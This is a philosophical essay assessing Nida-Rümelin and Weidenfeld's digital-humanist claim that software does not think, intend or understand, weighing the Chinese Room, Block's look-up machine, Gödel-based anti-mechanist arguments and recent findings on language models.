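# Julian Nida-Rümelin's argument that AI systems do not think or have intentions

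## What exactly do Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld deny?

The German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin holds that software does not will, feel, think or decide. He has taught philosophy and political theory at the University of Munich and served as Germany's state minister for culture. He developed the position with his wife, the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld, as part of an outlook they call digital humanism. They welcome digital technology as a tool but object to treating it as a person.

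In *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) give the example of a car's navigation system that announces "Turn right". Since commands usually come from someone who wants something done, the driver easily believes that the system intends to make the car turn. They call this a mystification because the driver has mistaken the simulation of a mental state for its realisation. Speaking as if the system had intentions does no damage unless one believes that it has them. Klaus Staudacher, who works with Nida-Rümelin at the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), said in their joint interview, bidt's *Digital Humanism*, that it is unproblematic to say a spam filter has "decided" an email is spam, as long as people mean the word as a metaphor. The filter's programmers and trainers had set the criteria beforehand.

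The position has stayed much the same through several texts. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's original book, *Digitaler Humanismus*, appeared in 2018, and an open-access English edition followed in 2022. Nida-Rümelin's short chapter *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* (2022) sets out the case against AI minds. In autumn 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld published an updated and enlarged paperback of their book, *Was kann und darf Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("What can and may artificial intelligence do?"). In "Philosophical Foundations of Digital Humanism", a chapter in the textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, edited by Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues (2024), Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher reject both the idea that humans are machines and the idea that machines are like humans. Large language models did not change Nida-Rümelin's mind. In the interview with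 bidt, he said that ChatGPT understands nothing and called it a plagiarism machine.

### Thinking, intending, simulating

Willing, feeling, thinking and deciding are different abilities, and an animal may have some without the others. In *What is digital humanism and what does it mean*, a bidt article on generative AI, Nida-Rümelin attributes feelings such as fear and joy, and sensations such as pain, to many species. He says that only humans can deliberate, which means letting reasons affect what one believes and does. On this view, a dog feels but does not deliberate. He and Weidenfeld hold that software does neither, and they need a separate argument for each claim, because proof that a chatbot cannot weigh reasons would not settle whether it has sensations.

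*Intentionality* is the philosophical term for being about something. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. An *intention* is one kind of state with this property, in which an agent is settled on doing something. Someone can believe that it is raining, and so have a state with intentionality, without intending to do anything. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that artificial neural networks do not realise intentionality. Staudacher writes in *Digital humanism* that today's AI therefore lacks beliefs, wishes, intentions, expectations and hopes.

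Their notion of an intention is more demanding than the everyday one. In *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI*, Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020) distinguish intentions, which result from weighing reasons, from inclinations such as hunger, which arise without any contribution from the person. They are responding to Andreas Matthias, who had argued that a chess program already counts as an intentional system because most people can follow its play only by saying that it "wants" to occupy a square or get its king out of the line of fire. Matthias took this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It treats such a description as justified if it is the simplest way to make correct predictions. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that a description can be useful without being true. They add that this one is unnecessary, since one can say instead that the program makes whatever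 moves suit the goal of winning, which its builders gave it. By their standard, much animal behaviour and perhaps some human behaviour also involves no intention.

Whether software could have mental states depends on what a mental state is. Behaviourists hold that having a mental state is nothing more than behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. In Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's example, saying that Jacob is in pain would then just mean that he cries out or jerks his hand from the stove. They find this absurd, because a patient in the dentist's chair can suppress every movement and still be in pain. They also argue that if behaviourism were true, the phone assistant Siri would have feelings very similar to a person's, since it can sound disappointed or worried.

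Functionalism can account for the dentist's patient. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role inside a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, pain is the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes distress, a wish for it to stop and, unless a stronger wish prevents it, a flinch. The patient has a state with that role, but also a stronger wish to let the dentist finish. Computationalists hold that thinking is a kind of computation, so a system running the right program would think. They can agree that Siri feels nothing, because Siri may be running the wrong program. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld aim much of their criticism at behaviourism, which they describe as the simplest interpretation of the view they oppose, but defenders of machine minds are more often functionalists or computationalists.

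Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's main tool against all of these theories is the distinction between simulation and realisation. To simulate a process is to reproduce its outward pattern, and to realise it is to carry it out. A computer model can simulate a storm accurately without producing any wind or rain. Their own example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which they say simulates a human player only on the surface, in the moves it makes, since no human brain could calculate so many positions. The distinction is less clear for processes such as addition, because a calculator that reproduces the pattern of addition seems simply to add. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld waver on such cases. In the same chapter, they write that computers "perform" thought processes such as algebraic operations faster than people do, and that a robot's calculating is only a simulation of calculating. A computationalist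 thinks that a system that reproduces the pattern of thinking does think, just as the calculator adds, while Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think it only simulates thinking, as the computer model only simulates a storm.

### Two meanings of strong and weak AI

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject two theses. *Strong AI*, as they use the term, is the thesis that there is no categorical difference between human thought and computer processes. *Weak AI* is the thesis that software could in principle simulate all human thinking and deciding, whether or not the simulation would be real thinking and deciding. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin describes the difference between the two theses as one between identification and simulation.

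The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" come from the American philosopher John Searle, who first used them in a different sense. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the paper that introduced the Chinese Room thought experiment, weak AI was the claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance for testing psychological hypotheses. Searle had no objection to it. Strong AI was the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other cognitive states. By 1990, in "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?", a paper Nida-Rümelin cites, Searle was using "weak AI" for the view that computers can simulate mental processes. That is close to Nida-Rümelin's sense, and Searle accepted this view too. The two philosophers therefore disagree about more than terminology, since Searle thought a program might reproduce a thinker's performance without thinking, while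 Nida-Rümelin thinks no program could reproduce all of that performance.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also use "strong AI" differently from Searle. For Searle, it is the view that the right programs would amount to a mind. In *Digital Humanism*, it is the view that human thought and computing do not differ in any essential respect, which few computationalists would accept about a pocket calculator. Refuting this second view would not show that computers don't think, because they might do another sort of thinking even if human thought differs categorically from everything they do. In their introduction, however, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld give a version closer to Searle's, on which software systems have consciousness, make decisions and pursue goals. They have to refute that version to show that software has no will, feelings, thoughts or decisions.

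In the book's afterword, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe two ways of arriving at strong AI. A materialist regards the brain as just a complex computer and expects talk of mental states to die out as science advances. An animist, as in many Hollywood films, regards the software as a being with a mind. The pairing is odd because the materialist does not want to attribute beliefs or feelings to anything, including people.

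Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject weak AI as well as strong AI, unlike Searle, who rejected only strong AI. They find weak AI "too weak" as an alternative. If software can in principle simulate all human abilities, they ask, how could anyone determine the differences between human and artificial intelligence? This has some force as a worry about evidence, because no test of performance could distinguish a person from a perfect simulation, and a humanist would have to appeal to something that such tests don't detect. As an argument that no difference would remain, it is hard to reconcile with their example of the dentist's patient, who is in pain whether or not an observer can tell. Neither version shows that weak AI is false, since an unwelcome thesis may be true. To show that it is false, they rely chiefly on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result about the limits of formal proof.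 In the afterword they call the results of Gödel and other logicians a "conclusive refutation" of weak AI.

### Impossible, or only absent so far?

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld often qualify their claim about software with "as things stand". They explain in a footnote that they capitalise "Artificial Intelligence" to leave open whether any exists. Elsewhere they drop the qualification and make two claims that better engineering would not affect. In chapter 3 they deny that a digital process is the same thing as the mental process it imitates, "even if that simulation were perfect". In chapter 11 they write that the model of a digital computer cannot capture human reason, and that formal methods will never fully capture the complexity of human reasoning.

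In Chapter 20, however, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that an emergentist cannot rule out that software-controlled systems will one day have mental states, and even the capacity for insight. Emergentism is the view that the properties of a higher level, such as the biological, do not reduce to those of a lower one, such as the physical, although the two levels are compatible. They see no principled argument that restricts feelings, beliefs and decisions to biological matter. They also point out that biology is full of gradual transitions: a newborn child probably has no beliefs and pursues no intentions, and a few months later it undoubtedly has both. On this account, talk of a navigation system's intentions is a mystification at the current state of the technology.

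The concession in chapter 20 is conditional, applying to those who adopt the emergentist perspective. But Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin had already written in 2020, without that condition, that they by no means exclude AI systems with reason, freedom and autonomy at some point in the distant future. They wanted to show that their case did not rest on membership of the human species. Staudacher allows for the same possibility in his later article, but adds that today's AI, including ChatGPT and AlphaZero (a program that taught itself to play board games), definitely does not have these capacities yet.

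The appeal to Gödel suggests that the denial is not only about present technology, since a theorem would still hold however much machines improved, and a claim about current software would hardly need one. The 2020 paper does fit the narrower reading, because it says that complex AI systems will lack the necessary reason and freedom for the foreseeable future. If that reading is right, the sentences about perfect simulation and about "never" could be overstatements.

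They may instead mean to distinguish algorithmic systems from all others. The denial would then be permanent for purely algorithmic systems, and only machines of some other kind might one day think. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin similarly limit their argument from logic to AI systems that work purely at the level of symbol processing. In the interview with bidt, Staudacher likewise says that no machine will relieve people of weighing reasons, "at least as long as artificial intelligence is based on algorithms". This reading makes the position consistent, but it also makes the concession much smaller. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld insist that neural networks and deep learning are algorithmic too, so the machines that might one day think would have to be something other than improved versions of present AI. The reading also seems to fit poorly with chapter 20, which describes the systems that may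 one day have minds as "software-controlled".

The wording of chapter 3 allows a further interpretation. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld deny there that mental states are identical even with brain states. They think that brain processes realise human mental states, or at least correlate with them. When they write that a perfect digital simulation would not be identical to the mental, they are saying about computers what they also say about brains, and this leaves room for a computer that realises a mind. Their claim about realisation is weaker. They write that there is "nothing to suggest" that digital processes can realise mental states, which is a claim about the evidence and could change with it.

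On this interpretation, chapters 3 and 20 fit together well, but chapter 11 still fits awkwardly. If a program determines every output of a machine, the machine will produce only what an algorithm can produce, whatever mental states it has. If insight exceeds what any algorithm can do, the emergent mind would have to either make the machine depart from its program or have no effect on what the machine does. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would find the second option hard to accept, because they hold in chapter 20 that human reasoning has a causal effect on the physical world.

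The two interpretations also differ in what could count against Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld. If they are describing the technology of 2018 or 2022, a sufficiently different system built since then might already have made their description out of date. If they are making a claim about algorithms as such, no system's performance could refute it, and the claim is only as good as the arguments from the Chinese Room and from Gödel's theorem.

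## Does the Chinese Room show that software understands nothing?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by conversation. In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think passing proves little. By their account, Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, passed in 2014, but they deny that this proves any resemblance between the program and a human.

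Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's main illustration is the film *Ex Machina*, in which a programmer, Caleb, has to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Ava's inventor has trained the robot on faces and voices recorded through the world's phones, so it can produce the right expression at the right moment. Caleb falls in love and helps Ava escape, and the robot leaves him locked in the house to starve. They read the film as a warning against trusting expressive behaviour, but they also take Ava's apparent lack of scruples about killing as proof that the robot is not conscious. That is also an inference from behaviour, and a weak one, because some conscious human killers feel no remorse.

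Language models have since passed a standard version of the test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, and in 36% without that persona. They chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games.

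The result supports Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's distrust of the test. Most interrogators made small talk, and interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The persona instructions told the model not to show wide knowledge, so it passed partly by appearing to know less. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

### Behaviour without a mind

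Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue against behaviourism mostly with examples of hidden pain. Besides the dentist's patient who keeps still, they describe a "super-Spartan" who shows no emotion even in extreme pain. Both are in pain without showing the usual behaviour. Software, by contrast, shows the behaviour, and the question is whether it has the mental state.

The American philosopher Ned Block noticed this gap in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which Nida-Rümelin cites against behaviourism. People can fake pain, so pain behaviour doesn't guarantee pain. Intelligence seems different, because a system that could fake it perfectly in any conversation would apparently have to be intelligent.

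Block describes a machine that would seem intelligent without being so. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. In his thought experiment, a very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine would give sensible replies for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

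Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if Block is right, his argument is not enough to support Nida-Rümelin's. Block expected that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence is its own and not its parents'. He admitted he could not say exactly what sort of processing was required.

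Functionalists can accept that the look-up machine is unintelligent, because it has hardly any inner states that could play the causal roles they look for. The machine is therefore not a counterexample to functionalism, though Block also had doubts about functionalism and thought his argument removed one defence of it.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also use an argument from experience that applies to functionalism. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that even a detailed study of a bat's brain would not reveal what it is like to be a bat. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld take this to show that mental states are not identical with brain states or digital states. But nobody infers from Nagel's argument that bats feel nothing, so it cannot show that computers feel nothing either. Their argument about understanding relies on the Chinese Room, which Searle aimed directly at functionalism and especially,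 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, at its computational version.

### The person in the room

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room. Someone pushes slips of paper with Chinese characters through a slot in the door. The person looks up the characters in a manual written in her own language, copies out the characters it prescribes, and passes them back. A native speaker outside reads the answers and concludes that someone in the room speaks Chinese.

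Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that people who speak Chinese use its words to refer to objects, pursue aims with what they say, and form expectations based on what they hear. The room does none of this, they argue, so it only simulates an understanding of Chinese.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) had in mind programs that answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program should answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Searle imagines answering such questions in English, which he understands, and in Chinese, by following a manual. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good. Since he could follow any program this way and still understand no Chinese, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He later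 put the principle this way: syntax, the formal shape and rules of symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, their meaning.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call the room "functionally equivalent" to someone who understands Chinese, but that is true only of its answers. Functionalism also concerns what happens between question and answer. If the room is told that the restaurant has burnt down and then answers every later question about dinner accordingly, something in it plays part of the role that an expectation plays in a speaker. One can deny that this is a real expectation, but their description of the room does not show that it isn't.

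The best-known objection, the *systems reply*, is that the person is only one component, like a processor in a computer, and that the whole system of person, manual and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the manual and do all the work in her head. The whole system would then be inside her, and she would still understand no Chinese. He adds that the only support for the reply is the good answers, and that whether these are evidence of understanding is exactly what is in dispute. He also argues that the reply would make stomachs understand, since digestion can be described as information processing too.

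Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands. But in his version where the person memorises the manual, her ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the process she carries out understands it. What is true of a process need not be true of the thing that carries it out, even when the process happens entirely inside that thing. When a laptop runs a program that imitates an old games console, for example, the console's game can crash while the laptop works perfectly. Picturing a manual may also mislead our intuitions about present systems, since someone working through a large language model by hand would have to do billions of calculations for each word.

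According to the *robot reply*, a computer would understand if it controlled a body with cameras and limbs. The reply is relevant to the first item in Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's list because such a machine's symbols would be causally linked to objects. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he knows neither fact and understands no more than before. He adds that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is more than symbol manipulation.

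Systems built on language models can now do some of what the robot reply describes. Google's PaLM-E and RT-2, for example, have controlled robots using camera images and written instructions. Searle allowed for this kind of success in his answer. However, his answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because he again draws a conclusion about the whole robot from what the person inside knows.

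Even if all of Searle's answers work, his conclusion is narrower than "software understands nothing". He held that a machine could think, since the brain is a machine, and that an artificial machine with the brain's causal powers might think too. He also held that people run any number of programs. On his view, a program alone does not produce understanding, but something that runs a program may still understand. To conclude that ChatGPT does not understand, one must also assume that its hardware lacks the relevant causal powers. Searle thought it an empirical question which materials have them.

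### Does a computer follow rules at all?

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer manipulates symbols according to rules. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he called that assumption a mistake. Nothing in a chip is a 0 or a 1 by its physical nature. Engineers let one voltage count as 0 and another as 1, and they could in principle build an equivalent machine out of water pipes. The voltages are physical, but they are symbols only for someone who treats them as symbols. On the textbook definition of computation, Searle said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same formal structure as the program.

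Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld adopt this argument. They write that physics can describe a computer completely without referring to grammar or algorithms, so a computer follows rules only in the sense that its users interpret it as following them. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin calls the argument "radical, simple, and accurate".

The wall is a poor comparison because it doesn't respond to different inputs as a computer running WordStar does. If someone using WordStar had pressed a different key, a different letter would have appeared. The philosopher David Chalmers has developed this point into an account of what it takes to run a program, on which the machine's states must cause one another in the pattern the program specifies, and whether they do is a fact about the machine.

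Searle had already considered a stricter definition of computation. He thought it could probably exclude the wall but would not help, because calling a state computational still assigns it a role from outside. He also allowed that one might discover events in a brain with the same structure as a running program. This concession gives functionalists most of what they need, because if the causal pattern exists whether or not anyone interprets it, they can say that mental states consist in such patterns and avoid the word "syntax". Searle objected that the pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. A functionalist can agree and add that a person's pain may likewise have no causal powers beyond those of the neurons.

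A complete physical description of a brain would mention ions and membranes, but it would no more contain the meaning of "hamburger" than a description of a chip would. If that absence shows that computers have no meanings, it shows the same about people. Searle would reply that brains cause understanding and that people know this from their own case. That is a reason to credit brains with understanding, but not to deny it to chips. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld deny that human mental states are identical with brain states, so they have little basis for demanding that a computer's mental states appear in its physical description.

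Searle's second argument also conflicts with their claim, in the same chapter, that robots and software function according to an algorithm while humans do not, which they call one of the central differences. If algorithms exist only relative to users' interpretations, a computer considered in itself has no more of an algorithm than a brain has. Their appeal to Gödel's theorem requires a real difference between the two, so they would have to give up part of Searle's argument or explain how an observer-relative difference can matter so much.

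### Failures and copying

The chapter also contains a different kind of evidence, cases where software performs worse than people. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld point out that software fails the picture tests that websites use to tell people from programs, which any child can pass. They say that machine translation can never be perfect because programs don't understand language, that people are far better than software at recognising facial expressions, and that chess computers sometimes fail in positions a beginner would understand. The Chinese Room doesn't support these claims, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

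Several of the examples are out of date. Image-recognition software now passes such picture tests. Language models translate long texts fluently, though they still make mistakes, as human translators do. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld give no measurements for their claim about faces, so it is hard to say how far it was ever true. They already call the latest chess programs virtually invincible.

They also wrongly call Deep Blue a "bottom-up" machine, their term for systems that develop their own rules by learning. It was top-down in their terms, because IBM's engineers programmed its search and, with the help of grandmasters, set most of its standards for judging a position by hand. AlphaGo, the Go program they discuss a few pages earlier, did learn. The mistake matters because they infer from Deep Blue's occasional blunders that it understood nothing, and the blunders of a hand-built search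 program are weak evidence about systems that learn.

One could reasonably defend the examples by saying that failure reveals a lack of understanding, even though success doesn't prove understanding. But each time software stops failing at a task, that evidence is lost, and the case against its understanding has to depend more on Searle's argument.

Nida-Rümelin also calls ChatGPT a plagiarism machine. He and Dorothea Winter, a research assistant at the Humanistische Hochschule Berlin, explain this charge in a 2023 article in the newspaper *Die Welt*. According to bidt's summary, they say that such systems pick up phrases that occur in certain contexts and reproduce them, mostly with correct syntax but without semantics.

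If this were literally true, ChatGPT would resemble Block's look-up machine, and its apparent intelligence would belong to the people who wrote its training texts. Models do sometimes repeat passages from those texts. But Nida-Rümelin and Winter's own example, operating instructions in the style of Shakespeare, is evidence against it, because Shakespeare wrote no operating instructions to copy. AI systems have since also produced proofs that nobody had found before, which they could not simply have copied.

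Research on the internal workings of language models gives more direct evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced intermediate steps in one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented "Texas" internally before answering "Austin", and the researchers could manipulate that step. When it wrote verse, it identified possible rhyme words before starting a line. In an example from TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, it had selected "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" before it wrote the second line. The researchers also found circuits that did not depend on any one language. The same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, a result that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted.

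These findings count heavily against the plagiarism charge. A system that reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas" is combining information, which Block's machine never does. The findings do not refute the Chinese Room, since a person could do the same calculations by hand without learning that any of the numbers stood for Texas. They are a bigger problem for Searle's second argument, because although the researchers chose the label "Texas", no programmer had given the step its role. The researchers found the step in the trained model and could intervene on it, much as a physiologist might with a nerve.

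Philosophers still disagree about whether such systems understand anything. Luciano Floridi takes a position close to Searle's, and described language models in a 2023 article on ChatGPT as a form of agency without intelligence. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue the opposite, that sophisticated language models have understanding, beliefs and intentions. They start from what the models observably do, such as answering questions. They argue that answering a question suggests knowing something, and that knowing something implies believing it. They also reject the objection that a model is "just" a next-word predictor as a fallacy, because a correct low-level description does not exclude a higher-level one. Nida-Rümelin would reject their starting point and say that a chatbot only simulates answering. The Chinese Room is unlikely to persuade Cappelen and Dever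 of this, because anyone who thinks that a chatbot really answers questions can say the same of the room.

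## Does Gödel's theorem show that human thought is not an algorithm?

The Chinese Room does not count against weak AI, because the room's answers are good by assumption. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue from logic that software could not even simulate all human thinking. In chapter 11, they say Gödel proved that some true theorems have no mathematical proof, and they conclude that no algorithm could represent human thought as a whole. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine could follow without judgement, and a Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a device that follows one.

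### What Gödel proved

A formal system has an exact language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite series of such steps, so a machine can check it. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any consistent formal system that contains elementary arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. For any such system, there is a sentence of arithmetic that the system neither proves nor disproves.

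Take one such system, F. Gödel gave every sentence and every proof in F a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then construct a sentence G for which F proves the following equivalence:

G ↔ no number codes a proof of G in F

Suppose F proved G. Some number would code that proof, and F could prove this by calculation. F would then also prove that G has a proof in F, which is equivalent to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it amounts to the statement that F does not prove it.

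G is unprovable only in F. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a system that proves G in one line, and a machine can run the new system as easily as the old one. The new system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so does every later one built in the same way. Gödel's theorem thus rules out a single algorithm that lists all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write of truths that "cannot be mathematically proven" without specifying a system. Their conclusion about human thought would follow only if people could do better than every algorithm, and nobody has shown that people can recognise every truth of arithmetic.

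### Lucas and Penrose

Nida-Rümelin takes the missing step from *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), by the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas held that a machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. He inferred that for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence that the machine cannot produce as true "but which we can see to be true". He concluded that no machine is a complete or adequate model of the mind.

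In an interview with Simply Charly, Lucas described this argument as a dialogue between a mind and a machine that someone proposes as a model of that mind. The human has to outdo only that machine, so the argument does not require a truth that no machine can prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas wrote in 1990 that he was offering a schema for disproving each such proposal, not a knock-down proof that minds are better than machines.

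The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose made a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He reasoned that if mathematicians judged truth by following an algorithm, they could form that algorithm's Gödel sentence and see that it was true, although the algorithm could not establish it. He also connected consciousness with physical processes that no computer can simulate. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin endorses Lucas's conclusion but calls himself agnostic about whether consciousness depends on incompleteness. His case against weak AI does not require such a link.

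### Who knows that F is consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the main gap in 1960. The reasoning about G establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that conditional too. (A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G as well. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.) To outdo F, a person would have to know that F is consistent.

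Mathematicians have good grounds for believing that a simple system such as ordinary arithmetic never contradicts itself. But a program that simulated a mathematician would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by looking at it that it would never do so. Experts have misjudged far smaller systems. The logician Gottlob Frege built one as a foundation for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas's argument leaves open the possibility that people are machines but cannot work out which machines they are.

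Turing had already considered an argument like Lucas's in 1950, and replied that people often give wrong answers too. A faithful simulation of a mathematician would have to include the mathematician's mistakes and changes of mind. The computer's circuits could follow the program perfectly while its screen displayed sentences that contradicted one another, just as a working calculator would display "2 + 2 = 5" if someone had programmed it to. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a fallible program could still assert G, even for good but inconclusive reasons, as a person might. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld can hardly reply that people are infallible, since they describe humanists as fallibilists, who accept that any of their beliefs might be false.

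A further difficulty comes from Block's look-up machine, whose table covers hour-long conversations. A vastly larger table could cover a lifetime, since only finitely many conversations fit into a lifetime too. Nobody could build it, but weak AI is a thesis about what is possible in principle, and looking up entries in a table is an algorithm. So no theorem can rule out an algorithm that produces everything a person could type in a lifetime. Gödel's theorem is relevant only to an idealised mathematician with unlimited time.

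Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, arguing that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve. He favoured the first alternative but did not think that his theorem proved it. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, reports that the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski, following Gödel and other leading logicians, refuted both Lucas's argument and Penrose's. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld need to exclude the second alternative. They say in a footnote that true propositions of mathematics are in most cases not difficult to prove, but this leaves open the possibility that humans can never prove some of them.

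They also cite Turing in support, who wrote in 1938 that Gödel's theorem shows that no system of formal logic can make intuition unnecessary. But he did not conclude from this that machines could never simulate mathematicians. They quote his remark that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, which comes from a 1948 report in which he proposed educating machines.

Lucas replies to Putnam that anyone who offers a machine as a model of a rational mind is already claiming that the machine is consistent, so the human can accept that claim and assert G. This reply works quite well against a mechanist who names a particular machine and calls it consistent, but not against weak AI, which requires only that some suitable program exists.

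Penrose later tried to make the argument without relying on the mechanist's word. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of this version. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is then sound too, so I know its Gödel sentence is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, although it was supposed to capture what I can work out under the assumption. So I am not F.

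This is probably the best argument a defender has, because the person no longer needs to inspect F. It still depends on the premise that I know I am sound. David Chalmers objected in 1995 that this premise leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that I am a machine. If he is right, the contradiction gives Penrose no reason to reject the claim that I am F. A person or a machine could be sound without being able to know it.

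### First-order logic

Nida-Rümelin makes a separate mistake about first-order predicate logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, he writes that the incompleteness theorem rules out algorithmic proof writing in this logic. But as the computer scientist Georg Trogemann (2025) recounts, Gödel himself showed in 1930 that its rules of proof are correct and complete, meaning that they yield every formula that is true under all interpretations and no others. An algorithm can therefore check all possible proofs in order of length and eventually find one for any such formula.

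First-order logic has no decision procedure, an algorithm that determines in finitely many steps whether any given formula is valid. If a formula is not valid, the search for a proof may never end, and there is no general rule for when to give up. Alonzo Church and Turing proved this independently in 1936. They drew on Gödel's methods, but the result does not follow from incompleteness alone. The philosopher Robert Hanna points out that some systems are complete yet undecidable. Others are incomplete but decidable, such as the elementary theory of commutative groups. Its axioms leave open how many elements a group has, but an algorithm can decide what follows from them.

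Nida-Rümelin may be thinking of a fact that logic students learn early on: predicate logic has no equivalent of the truth tables that settle every question in propositional logic. But in the same footnote about easy proofs, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld make the stronger claim that for some of these proofs, no Turing machine produces the sequence of propositions step by step. That cannot be right, because a proof is a finite sequence, and for any finite sequence there is a Turing machine that prints it.

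### Could a deterministic machine invent anything?

Nida-Rümelin's second argument against weak AI comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In chapter 4, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that if people were like deterministic machines, whose present state fixes the next one, a fortune teller could in principle predict their actions. Since actions depend on beliefs, the fortune teller would also have to predict beliefs, including the discoveries of future societies. But someone who could predict those discoveries in detail would already have them, so they would not be new. Nida-Rümelin thinks it more plausible that weak AI is false than that genuine innovation does not exist.

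The argument does not justify its step from an outcome being fixed to someone being able to know it. The digits of π were fixed long before anyone calculated them, yet calculating another billion still produces new knowledge. Even complete knowledge of a deterministic machine may not be enough to predict what it will do. In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The only practical way to find out what many programs will do is to run them.

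Popper's own reasoning applies to machines as well as people. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A society of deterministic machines therefore could not foresee its discoveries either. Popper did reject determinism, but our inability to predict next century's science does not establish that he was right.

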